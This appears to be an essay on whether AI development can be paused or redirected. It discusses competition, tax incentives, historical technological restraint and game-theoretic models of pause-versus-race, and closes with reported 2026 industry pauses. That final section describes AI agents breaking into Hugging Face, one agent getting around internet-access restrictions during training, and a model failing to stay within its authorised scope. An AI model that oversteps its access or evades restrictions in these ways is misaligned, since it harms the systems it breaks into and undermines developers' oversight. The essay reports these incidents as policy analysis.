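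Barnett and colleagues infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem, and that if one company declines to build something, another will. They expect AI to eventually replace workers, because a tool that helps someone clean a room still needs that person there, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody present.

They also address the objection that governments restrained nuclear power. Countries could give it up with little loss, they argue, because coal, oil and gas could do the same job. A better test, they say, is a technology with no substitute, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built and stockpiled despite efforts to limit them. In the 1990s the American government tried to restrict strong encryption, but its efforts collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet.

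Luke Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never on carts, although their porters could have used wheelbarrows. So people do not always adopt the efficient solution. This is a good objection to the claim that inventions arrive on schedule. It is weaker against the claim about the long run, because Mexico has had wheeled transport ever since the Spanish conquered it, and Dafoe's theory of competition predicts that useful devices will spread in this way.

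Drago also calls the argument unfalsifiable. If a technology arrives late or never, the argument's defenders can say that it didn't offer a decisive advantage. Barnett and colleagues do admit that human cloning looks like a real counterexample. They reply that cloning would take decades or centuries to give a country any advantage, and that it became possible only about a generation ago. That may be true, but they never say how large an advantage has to be, or how soon it has to come, before restraint becomes impossible.

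The evidence from simultaneous invention is also much stronger against a single laboratory that hopes to stop AI by abstaining than against a rule that covers all laboratories. Hall and Héroult worked an ocean apart, but both lived in industrial countries where dynamos had recently made electricity cheap and a new way to make aluminium could make its inventor rich. Their story shows that the world would have had cheap aluminium even if Hall had given up, but not what would have happened if a law or a tax had removed the reward for everyone at once.

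### Changing the order

Dafoe, who now works at Google DeepMind, agrees that competition limits what people can do, but thinks they still have some options. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he discusses *differential technological development*, or speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones so that the protective ones arrive first. For example, someone could have invented the seatbelt before the car. Researchers can also develop a vaccine before a disease spreads, or make a substitute such as solar power cheap enough that people prefer it to coal.

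A small calculation shows why the order could matter even if everything gets built eventually. Suppose that a dangerous ability appears in 2030 and a defence against it in 2034, and that in each year between them there is a 5 per cent chance of disaster. The chance of a disaster before the defence arrives is

$$1 - 0.95^4 \approx 0.19$$

If people delay the dangerous ability by two years and the defence still arrives in 2034, the risk falls to about 10 per cent. But if the delay also holds up work on the defence by two years, the gap remains four years and the risk remains 19 per cent.

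Dafoe considers the idea very important but doubts that people can use it often. A person has to find two workable paths, and companies are already searching hard for the next workable technology because it would make them rich. Then the person has to predict where each path leads, including the later inventions that come from it.

Dafoe illustrates the difficulty with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give answers that people prefer. Researchers who worried about advanced AI helped to develop the method. But an assistant that ignores its instructions is a bad product, so companies would have wanted something similar before long, and Dafoe guesses that the early work might have brought the method forward by only about two years. The method also made AI systems easier to sell. He concludes that safety researchers should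 look for problems that the market will not solve in time, such as how to detect a system that hides what it is trying to do.

His doubts apply more to some projects than to others. People could predict that someone in a fast vehicle might fly through the windscreen without foreseeing suburbs or motorways. Predicting that one design for AI will lead to a freer society than another is far harder. Dafoe's employer also develops frontier models, so a view that favours safety work alongside development suits it. That is no reason to reject the view, and people outside the companies sometimes reach a similar one. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, for instance, supports slowing the development of more capable systems but opposes giving up technical safety research to campaign for a slowdown.

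### Changing the incentives

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that better machines do not automatically make workers better off. In their account, wages rise when machines create new tasks for people and workers have enough power to claim a share of the gains. British factories raised output for decades before most workers' wages rose much. Acemoglu and Johnson think today's researchers could build AI that helps nurses, teachers and electricians do more, but that companies concentrate on replacing people, partly because of what their leaders admire and what governments reward.

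Taxes are one example. In 2020 Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the United States taxed labour at 25 per cent or more, but equipment and software at only about 5 per cent. Suppose that a job costs $100 before tax if a person does it and $110 if a machine does it. If the tax rates were equal, the employer would choose the person. At rates of 25 and 5 per cent, the person costs $125 and the machine $115.50, so the employer buys the machine even though it uses more resources. This gives inventors a reason to design more such machines.

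A tax can save a job only where the machine costs nearly as much as the worker. If the machine cost $20, no likely tax would be enough, and Barnett and colleagues expect AI to become that much cheaper than people in nearly all work. The size of the cost difference is therefore an important part of the disagreement, and it probably varies a great deal between, say, translation and nursing. A country that taxes automation may also lose its software industry to foreign competitors, but a nurse's visit is hard to import.

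In *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026), G. Pascal Zachary complains that even politicians who want to protect workers describe AI as a force from outside society. His main example is the American senator Bernie Sanders, who warned in 2025 that automation might destroy nearly 100 million jobs in ten years, and who proposed a 32-hour week and national health insurance. Zachary objects that such proposals help people adapt to AI but leave its design to others. He wants society to supply a humanistic "motor" for AI as well as guardrails. This fairly describes what Sanders's plan lacks, but Zachary says much less than Acemoglu and Johnson about what a government would have to do.

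Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, objects more generally that Mechanize's argument for a fixed course assumes humanity will remain as badly coordinated as he admits it is now. If people became better at acting together, they could choose which technologies to develop. His objection shows that the future need not resemble the past, but it does not show that AI developers will learn to coordinate soon enough.

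### Technologies that people held back

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, collected examples of technological restraint in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), including nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological weapons and a Soviet computer network. He argues that historians probably undercount such cases, because a weapon that nobody built leaves few traces and people later assume it could never have worked. But his list may also include cases that were not restraint. He attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to the idea that petrol cars were more masculine, though poor batteries may explain it better. He also includes a ban on firearms in Tokugawa Japan, although farmers there kept their guns.

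Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, makes a similar case in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She lists valuable technologies that people have slowed for safety or ethical reasons, from gene drives to strep A vaccines. She thinks economic forces are weaker than most people believe. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although infections were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year.

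These examples combine cases of refusing a technology, delaying it and replacing it, which have different lessons for AI. Solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spreading particles in the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight, has so far been refused. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that it could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at about a thousandth of that in cost. Climate scientists treated the subject as taboo until the editor of a major climate journal broke with this in 2006, and activists have since blocked even small experiments. However, no company could charge the world for a cooler planet, so nobody has had a strong private reason to go ahead, whereas an AI company can charge for each use of its model.

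In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to temporarily stop certain experiments that joined DNA from different species. Researchers complied, which gave them time to agree on how to contain their organisms. The next year they met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules under which most of the work resumed, and by 1978 bacteria were making human insulin. The pause worked partly because few laboratories had the skill to do the experiments, and most of those depended on public grants that a government could withdraw.

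When people turned away from nuclear power, they mostly replaced it with another technology. Italians voted against nuclear power after the Chernobyl accident, and American safety rules raised the cost of building a plant roughly tenfold, according to AI Impacts. With fewer plants to build, engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. Utilities burned coal and gas instead, as Barnett and colleagues would expect.

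Solar power shows that people can also create a substitute. The price of solar panels has fallen by roughly a fifth each time the total number ever made has doubled. After ten doublings, that leaves

$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$$

or about a ninth of the original price. Governments paid for many of the early doublings through subsidies, when the panels were still too expensive to compete. Drago considers this one of the best examples of differential technological development. Dafoe suspects that people exaggerate how far early investment can redirect technology, since solar panels might have become cheap before long anyway. The subsidies very likely brought the date forward, though it is hard to say by how much.

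Even nuclear weapons, which Barnett and colleagues regard as the true test, give a mixed result. By Maas's count, governments started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Many of those governments had American or Soviet protection, which was a kind of substitute for a bomb. This suggests that a country might give up a dangerous form of AI more readily if somebody guaranteed it the security or income it hoped to gain from the technology.

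AI Impacts sees reasons to doubt that norms would restrain AI as well as they restrained these technologies. An inspector can recognise a half-built nuclear plant, but a data centre that trains a dangerous model may look much like one that updates a search engine. And if a single powerful system could endanger the whole world, a rule that stopped nine projects out of ten would not be enough. But *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that regulators can prevent an invention more easily than they can stop people from copying it. If that is right, restraint is most likely to work before anybody has built the system.

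### Pausing when a rival might not

A government or company that wants to pause has to guess what its rival will do. Suppose there are two rivals, and each gets the following payoff, depending on what both choose.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 3 | 0 |
| **Race** | *T* | 1 |

Both do better if both pause (3 each) than if both race (1 each), and the one that pauses alone does worst. The remaining number, *T*, is what a player gains by racing while the other holds back. Let *q* be a player's trust, meaning the probability it gives to the rival pausing. The two choices are then worth

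$$\text{pause} = 3q, \qquad \text{race} = Tq + (1-q)$$

If *T* is 2, pausing is better whenever *q* is above one half. If *T* is 4, racing is always better by exactly 1, however much the players trust each other. In general, trust can help only if *T* is less than 3, and the player then needs

$$q > \frac{1}{4-T}$$

People who say that a race is unavoidable usually assume that *T* is high. Grace questions this assumption for AI, because the winner of a race might build something that destroys the winner too. She compares three games. In an ordinary arms race, a player loses 1 by building weapons, and a player who builds alone takes 10 from the other. In the "suicide race", anyone who builds destroys everything. In the version between them, building has a 50 per cent chance of destroying everything, and a player does best to build if the other builds and stop if the other stops.

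Suppose the probability of disaster is *p* and the other numbers stay the same. If the rival stops, building is worth 9 − 20*p* and stopping is worth 0, so stopping is better only if *p* is above 45 per cent. If the rival builds, building is worth −1 − 10*p* and stopping is worth −10, so stopping is better only if *p* is above 90 per cent. Grace says that she made the numbers up, and human extinction should surely count for more than the loss of ten units, in which case even a much smaller risk would be a reason to stop. But leaders who think the risk is 2 per cent and leaders who think it is 50 per cent may be playing different games without realising it.

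Institutions can change both the payoffs and the trust that a pause requires. Suppose that *T* is 4, but inspectors catch half of the players who race while their rival pauses, and other countries then impose a penalty worth 4. The average payoff from cheating falls to 4 − 0.5 × 4 = 2, and a pause becomes possible. Inspectors also make pausing less dangerous if they warn a player early that its rival is racing. If the warning raises the payoff from pausing alone from 0 to 0.5, the trust required falls from one half to one third.

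More competitors make a pause harder to achieve. Suppose a laboratory has several rivals, and the pause fails if any of them races. If each rival independently has a 90 per cent chance of pausing, the chance that all of them pause is 59 per cent with five rivals and 48 per cent with seven. With *T* at 2, the laboratory should pause if it has five rivals and race if it has seven.

Dafoe suggests that AI might eventually help rivals reach agreements. Each side could put an AI negotiator into a sealed computer, which would output only a proposed deal or a notice that there is none. Neither side would learn the other's secrets by bargaining. Nobody has tried this between governments, and each government would have to worry that somebody had planted a hidden instruction in one of the negotiators.

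### When people believe that a race has begun

The game also shows when a mistaken belief that the other player will race can start a race. If *T* is 2, both players race if each thinks the other is only 40 per cent likely to pause, but both pause if each thinks the chance is 60 per cent. If *T* is 4, they race whatever they believe, and a player who paused out of hope would only let the other take advantage.

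Zachary argues that warning that a rival may build a powerful weapon can start a race to build it, because the reader concludes that the only defence is to build it first. Zachary's example is the letter that Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in August 1939, most of which was written by the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard. It warned that a chain reaction in uranium might lead to extremely powerful bombs, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. Germany never made a sustained effort to build the bomb, and Einstein came to regret signing the letter.

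The letter probably did less on its own than this suggests. Roosevelt's new uranium committee began with only $6,000 for materials, and the American programme grew large after British scientists reported in 1941 that a bomb was practical. The fear of a German bomb was also reasonable in 1939, since German chemists had discovered fission. Later events support Zachary's point better. By the end of 1944, an Allied intelligence mission had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the work at Los Alamos continued. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, and hardly anyone followed him. By then the programme had a purpose in the war with Japan, as well as factories, staff and a budget.

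Szilard tried restraint as well as racing. He urged physicists outside Germany to keep their fission results secret, and Enrico Fermi agreed not to publish his finding that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists relied on heavy water, which they struggled to obtain. It is hard to know how much the secrecy contributed to this, but secrecy required only a small group of scientists to cooperate.

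Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, looked for beliefs about inevitability in one text from each of three camps in the debate over AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns that AI could kill everyone, the investor Marc Andreessen wants to develop it as fast as possible, and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) studies the harm AI does now, especially to marginalised people. Oldenburg and Papyshev compared what each wrote about the future, the social order, science and people's power to change events. They conclude that all three treat the future as settled unless people accept their own remedy, whether a global halt, free markets or community control. They worry that this narrows the policies governments consider.

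Three texts can't represent everybody in these camps, and Oldenburg and Papyshev call their study a snapshot. They also say they do not know how such ideas reach policymakers. They use "deterministic" too broadly. MIRI warns of disaster if AI development continues, but it also calls for an international agreement to halt development, which would make no sense if it thought the outcome was certain.

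Their examples from governments are more relevant to self-fulfilling beliefs. They quote a line in a 2025 American executive order that the country must "act decisively to retain global leadership" in AI, which could prompt China to compete harder. They also cite a 2022 study by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach, who found that the governments of China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable in their official strategies. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that such promises attract investment, and that the investors then need the promises to come true. This seems plausible, though comparing documents cannot show how much of the investment would have happened anyway.

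Critics often say that talk of inevitability discourages citizens from imagining alternatives. Dafoe replies that false hope also does harm. People who want to improve the future have limited time and money, and a "naive model of what's possible" leads them to spend both where competition will undo whatever they achieve. For example, a campaign that persuades one careful laboratory to close may only send its customers and staff to a less careful one. The same money might have funded inspectors who could make a joint pause safe.

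Dafoe and his critics are therefore each right in different circumstances. If a developer would gain little by racing while its rival pauses, pessimism does damage because it destroys the trust that would have been enough for both to pause. If the gain would be large, trying to build trust is wasted effort until the incentives change. Which case describes a particular race is a question of fact, and rivals have a reason to mislead each other about it.

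### The pauses and agreements of 2026

AI companies stopped some of their work in 2026, usually after an accident. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. This came after its agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

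On 20 September another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). According to Reuters, the company also shelved the October release of a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

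OpenAI gave something up by pausing, which is evidence that a company in a race can stop. But its rivals did not pause with it. Anthropic released a new flagship model on 22 September, and Google announced one on 30 September. In February, Anthropic had also weakened a promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. One would expect this from a company that thinks pausing alone is the worst outcome.

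Amodei called for a slower pace in an essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside the companies, the industry to coordinate its pace, and governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that. This was a sensible place to begin, because a company can admit evaluators without first trusting its rivals, and the evaluators' reports could give those rivals better grounds for trust. Coordinating the pace is harder, because each company must believe that the others will keep to an agreement, and competition law may limit what they can agree to.

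President Trump, who disagreed with Amodei, said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, external auditors and board oversight. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. In the game, auditors might raise trust if they publish what they find, but with no legal penalty for breaking the accord, a company still gains as much as before by racing while another pauses.

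The United States also announced a continuing dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Axios, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), reported that the next exchange was due by November. An incident channel could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. Neither arrangement limits what anybody may train or gives either country a way to check the other's data centres. They may still be a useful first step. American and Soviet leaders set up a hotline in 1963, nine years before they signed their first agreements to limit nuclear arms.

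None of this refutes Barnett and colleagues, who accept that people can delay a technology but deny that they can give it up. A delay of two weeks, or even two years, would be barely noticeable in a course of events that they measure in decades. A counterexample would be a system that several companies knew how to build, and would have profited from quickly, but that none of them built for a generation. Even then, Barnett and colleagues might answer that a generation is too short, as they do about cloning. A failed pause would not prove them right either, since the companies might fail for lack of inspectors or penalties that governments could have provided.

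Even if they are right about where AI will end up, a delay can be valuable as long as work on defences continues during it, so it matters what each pause covered. In 2026 both companies stopped some of their testing as well as their training. They had good reason to, because some of the break-ins had happened during tests, but they also need testing to learn what their models might do.
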